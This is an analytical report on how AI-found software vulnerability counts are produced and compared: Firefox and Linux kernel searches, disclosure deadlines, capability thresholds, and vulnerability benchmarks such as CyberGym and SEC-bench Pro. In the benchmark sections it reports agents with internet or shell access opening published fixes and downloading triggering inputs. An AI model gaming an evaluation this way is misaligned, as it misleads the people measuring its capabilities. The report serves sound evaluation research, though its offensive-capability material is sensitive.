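Anthropic's main totals had apparently not changed by the end of November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), published on 30 November, still gives 5,087 vulnerabilities reported and 629 patched. The 18,000 is a separate count of problems that Anthropic says it fixed in its internal systems. Outsiders can't check this count against maintainers' records, and a "security issue" on a company's network may not be a software vulnerability.

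A smaller count appeared in December. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test of ways to find logic bugs, in which Claude models searched older versions of several projects. Besides the bugs the researchers were looking for, the models found 316 others. Maintainers had already fixed or knew about 189 of them, and Anthropic was reporting the remaining 127. The researchers used a language model to verify the findings and remove duplicates, so maintainers may not accept all 127. Anthropic published the breakdown, and quoting 316 as the number of new bugs would overstate it by a factor of about 2.5.

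The most important change is to the disclosure deadlines. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days to fix high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days to fix the rest, instead of 90. These deadlines apply to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic will also publish full details 30 days after a patch instead of 45. It argues that fixes no longer have to be made at human speed and that others are now likely to find the same bugs.

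Shorter deadlines should let outsiders check Anthropic's totals sooner. However, the policy won't cover findings that nobody has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner. If most new reports are still sent without human review, most of the total will have no publication deadline. Anthropic is also giving maintainers 30 more days on severe flaws that have already passed the 90-day deadline, so some details due in November will appear in December or later.

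## Using counts to compare models and judge capability thresholds

Two developers' totals are hard to compare because their models usually searched different projects. The comparison is easier when two models search the same software and the same maintainers rate the findings, as happened with Firefox. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic presented the increase as evidence of the newer model's performance, but other things had changed besides the model.

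### Two searches of Firefox

Anthropic's researchers started the earlier search. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, they used Claude on Firefox's JavaScript engine, sent Mozilla more than a dozen bugs with short test cases, and then worked with its engineers to search the rest of the code.

Mozilla ran the later search itself. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), its engineers fixed the bugs Anthropic sent in February and then built their own harness on top of their fuzzing system. The harness writes and runs a test case for each suspected bug and discards those it can't reproduce. Mozilla ran many copies at once, each assigned to a single file, and connected them to its systems for removing duplicates and tracking fixes.

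The table combines Mozilla's figures with those in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Finds 22 Firefox Vulnerabilities Using Claude Opus 4.6 AI Model* (2026).

| | Firefox 148 | Firefox 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
| Who led the search | Anthropic | Mozilla |
| Time spent | Two weeks in January | Not stated |
| Code searched | Nearly 6,000 C++ files | Files and functions Mozilla selected, number not stated |
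| Vulnerabilities | 22 | 271 |
| High severity | 14 | 180 |
| Moderate | 7 | 80 |
| Low | 1 | 11 |
| CVE identifiers | 22 | 3, shared with 45 other bugs |

The total and the number of high-severity flaws both rose about twelvefold, so the increase doesn't come from counting more trivial bugs. Counting CVE identifiers would show the opposite trend, because Mozilla gives each outside report its own identifier but groups the bugs it finds itself under shared ones.

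Most bugs that Mozilla rates "high" severity can't compromise Firefox on their own. Mozilla gives that rating if the crash looks like one an attacker could use, generally without building an exploit. Some of the findings also assume that an attacker already controls the sandboxed process that displays a website, and show only how to get out of it.

### How much of the increase the model explains

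Mozilla attributes the improvement to more capable models and much better techniques for using them, but doesn't say how much each contributed. In early trials of the new harness, Opus 4.6 found what Mozilla calls an impressive number of previously unknown vulnerabilities. The 22 flaws in Firefox 148 therefore don't measure what Opus 4.6 could do with Mozilla's pipeline.

Mozilla's figures for April allow a rough comparison of models within the same pipeline. Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes that month. Besides the 271 for bugs found by Mythos Preview, 41 were for bugs reported by outsiders and 111 for other bugs Mozilla found itself. Mozilla says roughly a third of the 111 were Mythos Preview's finds fixed in other releases, a third were other models' finds from the same pipeline, and a third came from other methods such as fuzzing. That gives Mythos Preview about 308 fixes and all the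 other models about 37, a ratio of roughly eight to one.

This ratio could be too high if Mythos Preview got more runs than the other models. Mozilla doesn't say how many runs each model got, and if Mythos Preview had eight times as many, both groups would have found the same number of flaws per run. The ratio could also be too low, because the other models searched first and Mozilla may have fixed the easiest flaws in February and March, leaving harder ones for Mythos Preview.

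The timing suggests that Mythos Preview made a large difference. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 each in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mozilla says it already had its new pipeline when it got access to the model, so the pipeline alone probably doesn't explain the April jump. However, Mozilla may also have been running the pipeline on a larger scale by then.

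In Anthropic's exploit test on known Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and Opus 4.6 twice. This is better evidence of a difference between the models, but it shows an improvement in exploiting flaws, and the improvement in finding them may not be as large.

Mythos Preview therefore probably explains much of the twelvefold increase, but the published figures aren't enough to work out its share. Mozilla could estimate that share by running Opus 4.6 in the finished pipeline on the same code with the same budget.

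### OpenAI's three Linux totals

OpenAI's October Linux run produced working root exploits for 948 flaws. Its report on the run compares the new model with GPT-5.5-Cyber, which, according to Fadilpašić, had "developed 24 local privilege escalation exploits". Dividing 948 by 24 gives an improvement of almost 40 times.

The 24 exploits and the 948 were produced under different conditions. OpenAI published the 24 in June, among other results, alongside *Daybreak* (2026), its announcement of new security tools. It also had hundreds of other Linux findings without an automatic proof. The 948 came from one large run that included a stage for writing exploits. IT之家's *OpenAI 扫描 Linux 内核发现 948 个可提权漏洞*, a Chinese news report, puts the cost of that stage at $775,900, nearly two thirds of the total. Without knowing the budget for the earlier work, nobody can tell how many exploits GPT-5.5-Cyber would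 have produced with the same money.

A July run with GPT-5.6 Sol is a much better baseline. iTnews' *Low-privileged accounts on unpatched systems as good as root* gives the results, and Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* reports that OpenAI used the same harness in October with the model it later released as GPT-6 Cyber.

| | July, GPT-5.6 Sol | October, GPT-6 Cyber | Change |
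|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws with a root exploit | 166 | 948 | 5.7 times as many |
| Model cost | $513,690 | $1,213,430 | 2.4 times as much |
| Cost per flaw | $3,094 | $1,279 | 59% lower |

Adjusting for the larger budget removes more than half of the apparent improvement, leaving the October run with about 2.4 times as many flaws found per dollar. Even this comparison is inexact, since the price of the same amount of computing may differ between the two models.

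Other people already knew about some of the October flaws. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that 588 of the 948 were previously unknown. The remaining 360 equals the sum of the 61 flaws that Linux developers had patched and the 299 under public discussion when OpenAI finished its analysis. If all 166 of the July flaws were new, the number of new flaws rose 3.5-fold, while the cost of each fell by only a third, from $3,094 to about $2,064. But some of the 360 may have become public during the ten days OpenAI spent on the scan and analysis, so the model could have found them before anyone announced them.

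OpenAI also compared GPT-5.5-Cyber with its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. IT之家 reports that the newer model did better even after the team removed a layer of technical guidance from its harness, the software around the model. A better harness can't explain that result, so the models themselves were probably improving at exploiting kernel flaws.

### Depletion and new code

In November OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated high severity. Mythos Preview had earlier found 180 in Firefox 150. Mozilla then hardened the code with "multiple generations of frontier models" before GPT-6 Cyber searched it, Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). The lower count is therefore not evidence that GPT-6 Cyber is the weaker model.

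To see how large this effect can be, suppose a program has 300 flaws, 100 easy to find and 200 hard. An older model finds 80% of the easy flaws and 10% of the hard ones, and a newer model finds 90% and 30%.

| Search | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model on the original code | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Newer model on the original code | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Newer model after the older model's finds are fixed | 18 | 54 | 72 |
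| The same, after new code adds 20 easy and 40 hard flaws | 36 | 66 | 102 |

The newer model finds 50% more flaws in the same code, but 28% fewer if it searches second. New code can then hide the difference almost completely. Searching second probably reduces the count by more than this estimate, because flaws that one model missed are likely to be harder than average for another model to find.

Researchers disagreed about depletion long before language models. Lbath and colleagues cite one study that found no clear depletion in mature software (Rescorla, 2005) and another that found fewer discoveries in OpenBSD after years of audits (Ozment and Schechter, 2006). Mythos Preview found its 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, and The Hacker News (2026) lists a 23-year-old OpenBSD flaw among the finds of OpenAI's programme. Both flaws must have been in the code before either study appeared. The audits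 had evidently removed many of the flaws that the auditors could find, but not all the flaws in the system.

In April, Mozilla claimed in *The zero-days are numbered* that it had seen no category of vulnerability that people could find and Mythos Preview couldn't. GPT-6 Cyber's 81 finds show that one model's search had left vulnerabilities in Firefox even after hundreds of finds, though some of the 81 may be in code that Mozilla added after April. They don't refute Mozilla's claim, because a model can find every category of vulnerability and still miss many examples of each.

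Lbath and colleagues studied public records of high and critical vulnerabilities that had been in the code for at least ten years. In the software they could date, the monthly number of such reports between July and October 2026 was 6 to 11 times its 2025 level. Most of the increase follows the overall rise in CVE records, but old flaws' share of the dated records also rose by 6 to 9 percentage points.

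Lbath and colleagues see no sign that this code is running out of flaws to find. Their evidence is good for the Linux kernel, where they know the age of most flaws, but outside it they could date only 2% to 3% of the records. The rise could also come from more searching rather than better models, because a thousand extra people using last year's tools on old code would find more old flaws too.

Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote in November that kernel fixes were arriving faster than new reports, and that this "sounds lovely if true" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*). This could be an early sign that undiscovered bugs were running out, or developers could have been working through a backlog.

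### What counts can say about capability thresholds

AI developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High level for cybersecurity and a Critical level above it. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* describes High models as ones that could help with anything from complex intrusions to developing zero-day exploits. Anthropic gave a broader standard when it explained in May why it hadn't released models like Mythos Preview to the public. It wrote that without strong safeguards, such a release would make it "dramatically cheaper and easier for almost anyone in the world to exploit flawed software".

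These descriptions combine several abilities, and a count of real vulnerabilities is evidence for only some of them:

| Ability | What a real-world count can show | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown flaws | That a model and its harness can do it | Software with known flaws, to measure what the model misses |
| Developing zero-day exploits | That it can, if someone tests the attacks under default protections | The same exploit tasks for every model |
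| Carrying out a complex intrusion | Very little | A simulated network with several defended machines |
| Helping almost anyone attack | Very little | A trial of ordinary users with and without the model |

The October Linux run is strong evidence of the ability to develop exploits, because each success ended with root access on an ordinary system. In a sample of 166 exploits, OpenAI identified ten techniques that outside kernel experts hadn't seen before, but iTnews notes that the company withheld those techniques and the name of the Linux distribution, so outsiders can't yet verify parts of the result. Mozilla's 271 fixes are good evidence of the ability to find flaws but much weaker evidence of the ability to exploit them, since Mozilla seldom tests whether an attack works.

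An intrusion also involves exploring a network, stealing credentials and moving between machines, and a list of flaws doesn't measure these skills. Testers measure them on simulated networks called cyber ranges. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's ranges from start to finish.

Counts are especially weak evidence about what unskilled people could do. Security specialists built OpenAI's pipeline, and over 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. Their results show what experts can achieve with a model, and a beginner using the same model might achieve far less.

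OpenAI doesn't seem to use a simple numerical cutoff for its capability ratings. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reported in August that the company rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High but not Critical, although in July that model had found 166 kernel flaws with working root exploits. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber a Critical rating.

A low count is poor evidence that a model falls below a threshold, because its developer may have spent little on the search or the model may have refused to help. On an OpenAI test of requests such as building exploit chains, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%, while the standard version of GPT-5.6 with its safeguards completed 1.5%. Refusals may not explain the entire gap, because OpenAI had given GPT-5.6-Cyber extra training, but a bug hunt with the standard version would still understate what the underlying model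 could do. A threshold test should therefore use a version that doesn't refuse.

Fixed tasks are better for comparing models. The benchmark *ExploitGym* gives each system the same 898 real vulnerabilities, each with an input that triggers the flaw, and asks it to build a working exploit. In their best configurations, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). Depletion doesn't affect this comparison, because solved tasks stay in the benchmark. But the benchmark starts from flaws that people have already found, so it can't replace a search of real software.

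### Why unchanged attack times don't settle the question

Lbath and colleagues found no sign in CISA's catalogue that attackers now strike sooner after a flaw becomes public. The median delay from CVE record to listing is still two to five days. One might expect faster attacks if models had become much better at building exploits, so the finding is a useful check on claims that AI has already transformed attacks, but it is weak evidence about what the models can do.

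The 2026 figure covers only records published up to mid-July. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, and GLM 5.3, the open-weight model that came close to it on browser exploits, wasn't released until August. Most attackers therefore probably had no access to a model that strong during that period.

The median also doesn't show how many flaws attackers exploited. If they exploited 10 in January and 20 in October, each after three days, the median would be three days in both months. The median finding is therefore compatible with a warning from Google's threat-intelligence group, reported by ITPro, that the number of exploited vulnerabilities was rising along a similar path to disclosures, which had more than doubled since the start of the year.

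The median also has little room to fall. CISA must gather evidence before listing a flaw, which takes time even if the attack began within an hour. Attackers who find a flaw themselves can use it long before a CVE record exists. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which zero-day attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure, so an increase in secret attacks now might not appear in the records until next year.

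Demonstrations are more direct evidence of capability. In one, GLM 5.3 developed attacks against six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each came out. The model is no less capable because attackers may not have adopted such methods or defenders may have blocked them. A shorter time to attack wouldn't prove that models had improved, since Mandiant measured a large drop in that time before language models were finding flaws in real software.

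### A fair comparison

To compare how well two models find real vulnerabilities, a tester should have both search identical, frozen copies of several projects. The copies should be newer than both models' training data, and the models should have no internet access, so that neither can look up a fix. Maintainers can keep patching the live software during the test, so a fair comparison doesn't require leaving users exposed.

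Testing models on several projects matters because a low count on one can reflect good software design. Mozilla's logs show that models repeatedly tried to escape the Firefox sandbox by a method that had worked for human researchers, and failed because Mozilla had since changed the design to block it. A model that specialises in such attacks would look weak on Firefox but might look strong on another browser.

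Testers should give each model the same budget and fix the number of runs in advance. A budget set in dollars helps buyers judge value for money, but one set in compute reveals more about the models themselves. The ranking may change with the budget, so testers should report results at several budgets. All models should use the same harness, and a second test could let each developer supply its own.

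The triage should be blind. The evaluators would pool the findings, rewrite them in one format, remove the model names and shuffle them before reviewers judge whether each flaw is real, how severe it is and which reports share a root cause. Otherwise, reviewers who expect the newer model to do better may give its doubtful findings more credit. Ideally, the reviewers would be the projects' maintainers.

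Suppose one model finds 60 confirmed flaws and another finds 80, with 40 in common. The comparison depends on the 20 flaws only the first model found and the 40 only the second found. If the models were equally good and each flaw were an independent trial, a split at least this uneven would happen 1–2% of the time. Real flaws often come in groups, so the evidence would be somewhat weaker. Repeated runs would show how much each model's total varies by chance.

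Mozilla says it is trivial to swap models in its pipeline, so it could run much of this test on Firefox. The blind triage would take the most work, because Mozilla's engineers would have to review every model's findings, including the many flaws they had already fixed.

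## Turning confirmed vulnerabilities into repeatable tests

Blind triage takes a lot of work because nobody knows beforehand which findings are real. A tester can avoid most of that work by using flaws that somebody has already confirmed and fixed. The tester restores the vulnerable version of the program, asks each model to find or trigger the flaw, and uses software to check the answer.

### Making one test item

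The first step is to find the change that fixed the flaw. Most of these datasets start from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, which saves an input that crashes a program and checks about once a day whether the newest version still crashes. OSS-Fuzz can therefore date a fix roughly but may identify the wrong change. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) describes an ImageMagick flaw for which OSS-Fuzz identified a commit that only updated the change log, when the real fix was somewhere among 14 commits. A binary search can find the fix in at most four builds by repeatedly building the middle version, running the saved input, and keeping whichever half contains the change from crashing to not crashing.

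The second step, building the old version, is the hardest to automate. ImageMagick relies on 15 separate components, and an old copy of ImageMagick often won't compile with their current versions. Some download addresses in old build scripts also no longer work. OSS-Fuzz's tool restores only the main program, while Mei and colleagues also restore each component to its version at the time and replace the dead addresses. In a random sample of 100 flaws, their system rebuilt the program and triggered the flaw in 81 cases, compared with 37 for OSS-Fuzz's tool. Of the 24 flaws in software with five or more components, their system reproduced 21 and OSS-Fuzz's tool reproduced none.

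Third, the tester needs an input that triggers the flaw. A fuzzer saves this input when it finds a flaw, but someone who finds a flaw by reading the code may not have one. Mei and colleagues cite an earlier project in which people spent over 3,600 hours making 368 reported vulnerabilities reproducible, or nearly ten hours each.

Fourth, the tester runs the input on both versions. If it doesn't crash the old version, or if it also crashes the fixed one, the tester discards the flaw. Using this check, Mei and colleagues found that 1,519 of 10,440 Google records (14.5%) were wrong, either because the crash wasn't repeatable or because the supposed fix hadn't fixed it. One record listed a change to a README file as the fix for a memory error. The real fix came nearly two years later, and until then the public record contained an input that triggered the unfixed flaw.

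The last step is the automatic grader, which makes the same comparison with the input a model submits. The tester compiles both versions with sanitizers, and the model passes if its input crashes the old version but not the fixed one.

### ARVO

Mei and colleagues used this process to build ARVO, a dataset of 6,138 flaws in 311 open-source C and C++ projects. Each flaw comes with a vulnerable and a fixed copy of the program that anyone can run or recompile. They started from 8,921 records and hadn't yet processed all of them, partly because some programs take hours to compile. Their latest rebuild took about four weeks on a server with 192 processor cores.

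Of the 6,138 entries, 1,550 are duplicates that share a fix with another entry, so there are fewer separate bugs than entries. Mei and colleagues keep the duplicates because extra triggering inputs help test whether a patch is complete. Only 221 entries have a known CVE identifier. OSS-Fuzz automatically classifies bugs as likely to affect security based on the crash, so some entries without a CVE identifier may be bugs that the maintainers wouldn't have accepted as vulnerabilities.

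Mei and colleagues estimate that ARVO lists the correct fix for 89.4% of flaws, based on a manual review of 300 of the 2,219 flaws that a second dataset also covers. When both datasets listed the same fix, it was correct 97% of the time, but when they disagreed, ARVO was correct 63% of the time. The flaws covered by both datasets are in simpler software, with an average of 0.83 dependencies against 4.05 for ARVO as a whole, so accuracy across the full dataset may be lower. In most of the errors, ARVO listed a change that stopped the crash without repairing the flaw, such as a new compiler setting.

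### CyberGym

ARVO collects software flaws but has no tasks or scoring. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds both. It has 1,507 tasks from 188 projects. Of these, 1,368 come from ARVO and 139 use newer flaws taken directly from OSS-Fuzz. The typical program has about 390,000 lines of code.

In the main task, level 1, an agent receives the vulnerable source code and a description of the flaw, usually about 24 words long. It has to produce an input that triggers the flaw, and it can test any number of inputs on the vulnerable program. GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions from the developers' notes on each fix. Wang and colleagues excluded flaws whose notes were vague or covered several fixes.

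The other levels change how much the agent is told. Level 0 leaves out the description, level 2 adds a report of the original crash, and level 3 also adds the patch and the fixed source code. In the original tests, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 9.4% of tasks at level 1 and 3.5% at level 0.

The best score in the original tests was 22.0%, by GPT-5 on a sample of 300 tasks. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, November 2026) reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had passed 1,286 of the 1,507 tasks, or 85.3%. Better models account for only part of this increase. The original tests stopped each agent after 100 steps, whereas Ding and Wu gave GLM-5.3 up to four hours per task with no step limit.

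### What other benchmarks tell the system

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) withholds any description that names the vulnerable function, because it would leave the agent with less to search. The benchmark's 344 tasks come from the Linux kernel and two browser engines, Google's V8 and Mozilla's SpiderMonkey. Two other benchmarks also cover repair. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) requires an agent to find a flaw, trigger it and patch it. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) covers the same stages with far fewer tasks, all prepared by hand.

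| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent is told | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, level 1 | 1,507 | Source code and a description of the flaw | The input crashes the old version and not the fixed one |
| SEC-bench Pro | 344 | Which source files to examine, the type of flaw and the expected error | The crash matches the intended flaw, according to a model that compares runs on three versions |
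| CyberGym-E2E | 920 | Source code and a working build environment | The input triggers a flaw, and the patch stops it and passes the developers' own tests |
| BountyBench | 40 | Source code, with limited tools | The agent finds, triggers or patches the flaw, and the patched software still works |

SEC-bench Pro still gives models more help than they would have in a real search, where a bug hunter doesn't know beforehand that certain files contain a use-after-free flaw. GPT-5.5, the best model Lee and colleagues tested, solved 58.4% of the tasks, including 77.4% of those on Linux but fewer than half of those on the browser engines. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 31%, but it ran out of time on 208 of the 344 tasks. The gap might have been smaller with a limit longer than 90 minutes per task.

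ZeroDayBench (2026) tests defensive work on what its title calls "unseen zero-day vulnerabilities". Lee and colleagues list it among benchmarks built by hand from real CVEs. A flaw with a CVE identifier is usually public, so it can be new to a model only if the model's training data predates its disclosure or the testers have altered the flaw.

### Answers in training data or online

Every CyberGym flaw had been patched for at least three months before Wang and colleagues included it, so a model may have seen the fix in training. They tested for this in four models by comparing each model's success rate on flaws disclosed before its training data ended with its rate on later flaws. None did significantly worse on the later flaws, but each model had only 88 to 142 of them, too few to rule out a moderate effect. GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, and chance alone would produce a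 gap that large about one time in eight.

Using only flaws from after a model's cutoff date leaves fewer tasks, and the supply runs out as new models appear. CyberGym's newest flaws date from April 2025, which is probably before the cutoff of GLM-5.3, released in August 2026. GLM-5.3 scored higher on the 139 newer tasks (92.1%) than on the ARVO tasks (84.6%). This is some evidence that it wasn't mostly remembering old fixes, but the newer tasks may be easier.

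A tester can also keep flaws private, as Microsoft did with the 21 that its staff planted in StorageDrive, but then outsiders can't check the labels or rerun the test. Real flaws in public software are harder to keep private because users need the fix. People who report such flaws could test models on them until the embargo ends, but they would need new flaws every few months.

Agents can also look up answers during the test. Lee and colleagues first ran GPT-5.5 with internet access, and it solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks. Logs from the online runs showed agents opening the fix for one flaw and downloading the original triggering input for another. In a new run without internet access, GPT-5.5 solved 106. The researchers tightened the grading at the same time, so the drop of 16 doesn't isolate the effect of cheating.

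Blocking internet access also takes away manuals and tools that a real researcher would use. A partial block may not work, because the agents in these runs reached the internet through ordinary shell commands as well as the built-in search tool. Ding and Wu switched off GLM-5.3's web tools but left it with a shell, and their paper describes no other block on network access.

### Flaws chosen because they crash cleanly

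The before-and-after check excludes any flaw that doesn't crash the program reliably. ARVO therefore contains no logic flaws and few that depend on precise timing. When Mei and colleagues tried their method on 100 Linux kernel bugs, the tests for 20 ran without causing a crash in the time allowed, mostly because of timing. OSS-Fuzz data is also limited to flaws that fuzzers can find. Much of the interest in language models is in finding flaws that fuzzers can't, such as the wolfSSL certificate flaw, and CyberGym can't measure progress on those.

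One remedy is to add flaws that people found in other ways. *ExploitGym* includes some from code audits of projects that OSS-Fuzz also tests. These flaws came without triggering inputs, so its developers had Claude Opus 4.6 write the inputs. This requires extra computation, and it may introduce a new bias if flaws that Claude couldn't trigger were left out.

Logic flaws would each need a test written by hand, which is one reason that benchmarks covering them are small.

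### Wrong descriptions and patches

Ding and Wu compared the description, patch and two program versions in every CyberGym task with the report of the original crash. They judged 338 of the 1,507 tasks (22.4%) inconsistent:

- In 205 tasks, the description also fits a flaw that is still present in the "fixed" version, usually because the fix was incomplete.
- In 110 tasks, the description and the patch both concern a different flaw from the one in the crash report.
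- In 14 tasks, only the description is misleading, for example because it names the wrong function.
- In 9 tasks, only the patch is wrong, which doesn't affect level 1 because neither the agent nor the grader uses it there.

Ding and Wu had a language model audit each task twice, and experts settled the 107 cases in which the two rounds disagreed. People then rechecked 90 of the other tasks without seeing the labels and changed the labels of two. The figure of 338 is therefore probably about right, though a task on which the model made the same mistake twice would not have gone to the experts.

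The alternative is to reject doubtful flaws while building the dataset. Shi and colleagues began with roughly 2,800 candidates. They dropped flaws with unclear or mixed fixes, failed builds or no usable developer tests, then had an expert review the rest. This left 615 tasks, or about 22%, and they later extended the benchmark to 920. Strict filtering gives cleaner labels but favours well-documented projects with simple fixes.

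### When the grader accepts or rejects the wrong answer

Even with correct labels, the before-and-after rule can pass an agent that triggered a different flaw. In one CyberGym task, the intended flaw was in how the text-layout library HarfBuzz reads certain font tables. GLM-5.3 submitted an input that crashed another part of the library. The fixed version also included an unrelated repair to that part, so the input didn't crash it and GLM-5.3 passed.

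Ding and Wu therefore checked which flaw each of GLM-5.3's answers had triggered:

| Result | Intended flaw | Another flaw | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed only the old version (pass) | 1,187 | 89 | 10 | 1,286 |
| Crashed both versions (fail) | 20 | 124 | 5 | 149 |
| No crash, or no answer | – | – | – | 72 |

If only the intended flaw counts, the score falls from 85.3% to 78.8%. Some of the 89 wrong passes result from errors in the benchmark, because an agent that follows a mistaken description will naturally trigger the wrong flaw. But 39 came from tasks in which Ding and Wu had found no inconsistency.

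The second row of the table shows the opposite error, in which a correct answer fails because the fix was incomplete and the input crashes both versions. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability completely. In the image library rawspeed, for example, developers added a missing check to the code for red and blue pixels but not to the nearly identical code for green ones. GLM-5.3's input triggered the intended flaw in the old version, then crashed the "fixed" version, apparently through the green code. At most 20 correct answers failed in this way, and counting all 20 as correct would raise the stricter score to 80.1%.

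One remedy is to replace the "fixed" version with a later one that has the complete repair, as Wang and colleagues did for 18 tasks. But a later version contains more unrelated repairs, which makes it easier to pass the test by triggering the wrong flaw.

Lee and colleagues instead run each answer on the vulnerable, fixed and latest versions, and use a language model to judge whether the crash matches the intended flaw. They checked nearly 600 of its judgments by hand. Across all the models they tested, agents solved a task 464 times, and a simple before-and-after rule would have rejected 204 of those solutions. That share is far higher than in CyberGym, partly because the rule required the fixed version to exit without any error, and a browser engine can end with an ordinary script error even when the flaw is gone.

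The language model that graded these answers made few mistakes, with 99.1% precision and 97.2% recall against the researchers' own review. No one has checked Ding and Wu's verdicts this way, so their 78.8% is less certain than it looks.

A shortcut can also make a task easier than the real attack. In an earlier SEC-bench Pro run, agents could test Linux inputs as root. GPT-5.5 triggered 73 flaws there that an ordinary user should be able to reach, but 49 of them didn't trigger from an ordinary account. Lee and colleagues then labelled each task with the privileges the attacker should have and reran the tests with those privileges.

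### Putting flaws into real code

A tester who adds a flaw to a program knows exactly where it is, and no published fix exists for that copy. One way to add flaws is to undo old fixes. Mei and colleagues tried to put 177 historical flaws back into a single version of the document processor Ghostscript. They succeeded with 45 and confirmed each one with the input that originally triggered it. Of the 132 failures, 63 happened because a simpler flaw crashed the program first, 42 because the old input no longer worked, and 27 because the surrounding code had changed too much to undo the fix.

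With a program that has 45 known flaws, a tester can let an agent search freely and measure its recall on those flaws. The agent may also report real flaws that aren't on the list, so someone still has to check the unexpected findings before calculating precision. Since the 45 flaws are historical, a model may reproduce them from its training data.

*CyberForge* (2026) instead adds synthetic vulnerabilities to open-source projects and produces a proof for each one. The proof shows that the flaw exists and that input can reach it, but doesn't carry out an attack. The flaws are meant for training security agents, and models trained on the agents' recorded attempts improved.

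The same method could produce test items, but an agent that remembers or can download the original project could find the inserted flaw by comparing the two copies. Testers could hide the flaw among harmless edits or use private code, though either would take more work. Models trained on inserted flaws may also learn to recognise how a particular tool inserts them, so the test should use a different insertion method from the training data. Even then, an artificial flaw may be easier or harder to find than one a programmer made by accident.

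### What a fixed set of flaws can and can't measure

A benchmark score is based on a known number of attempts, which most bug-hunting announcements don't give. GLM-5.3 failed 221 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, for a published score of 85.3%. With that many tasks, chance alone shifts the score by only about two points either way, whereas a score of 50% on a 40-task benchmark could be off by about 15 points. Anyone can also repeat the test with a new model. A full CyberGym run cost about $3,000 in API credits in 2025.

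These tests can also measure recall, but only for the listed flaws and only if the agent isn't told about them. GPT-4.1's 3.5% score at level 0 is close to a recall figure. GLM-5.3's 85.3% isn't, because it was given a description of what to look for. Neither score measures precision, since agents can make any number of failed attempts before submitting an answer. In a real search, people might have to read many of those failed attempts.

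Using historical flaws also sacrifices novelty, because someone has already found every one of them.

Also, no maintainer judges the result. Maintainers fixed the original bugs, but they may not have considered all of them vulnerabilities. For example, the grader would pass an input that lets a malicious server crash curl, although curl's rules usually don't count such crashes as vulnerabilities.

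### Benchmark runs that found new flaws

Some benchmark runs have found flaws that weren't in the dataset. While testing agents on CyberGym, Wang and colleagues found 759 inputs that crashed the patched versions of programs. They ran these inputs on the latest version of each program, and 35 still caused a crash. After tracing the causes by hand and removing duplicates, they identified nine previously unknown vulnerabilities. These had been in the code for at least 969 days on average.

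The researchers then had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search the current versions of 431 projects without any description of a flaw. GPT-4.1 produced 16 crashes from seven new vulnerabilities, and GPT-5 produced 56 crashes from 22. Both models found four of the same vulnerabilities, so the search added 25 and brought the total to 34. Wang and colleagues confirmed all 34 themselves. When they wrote the paper, developers had patched ten, and four had CVE identifiers.

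GPT-5 also had the higher benchmark score of the two models, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that CyberGym predicts success on real software. It may, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence.

The SEC-bench Pro runs produced a find with stronger outside confirmation. Lee and colleagues run every answer on the latest version of the software, where a crash suggests that the agent has triggered an unfixed bug. One such crash led to a flaw that let an attacker escape V8's sandbox. The researchers developed it into an attack that could run code of their choice, and Google fixed the flaw and paid them $20,000. Google also fixed a second V8 flaw but paid no bounty. A third flaw, in SpiderMonkey, was a duplicate.
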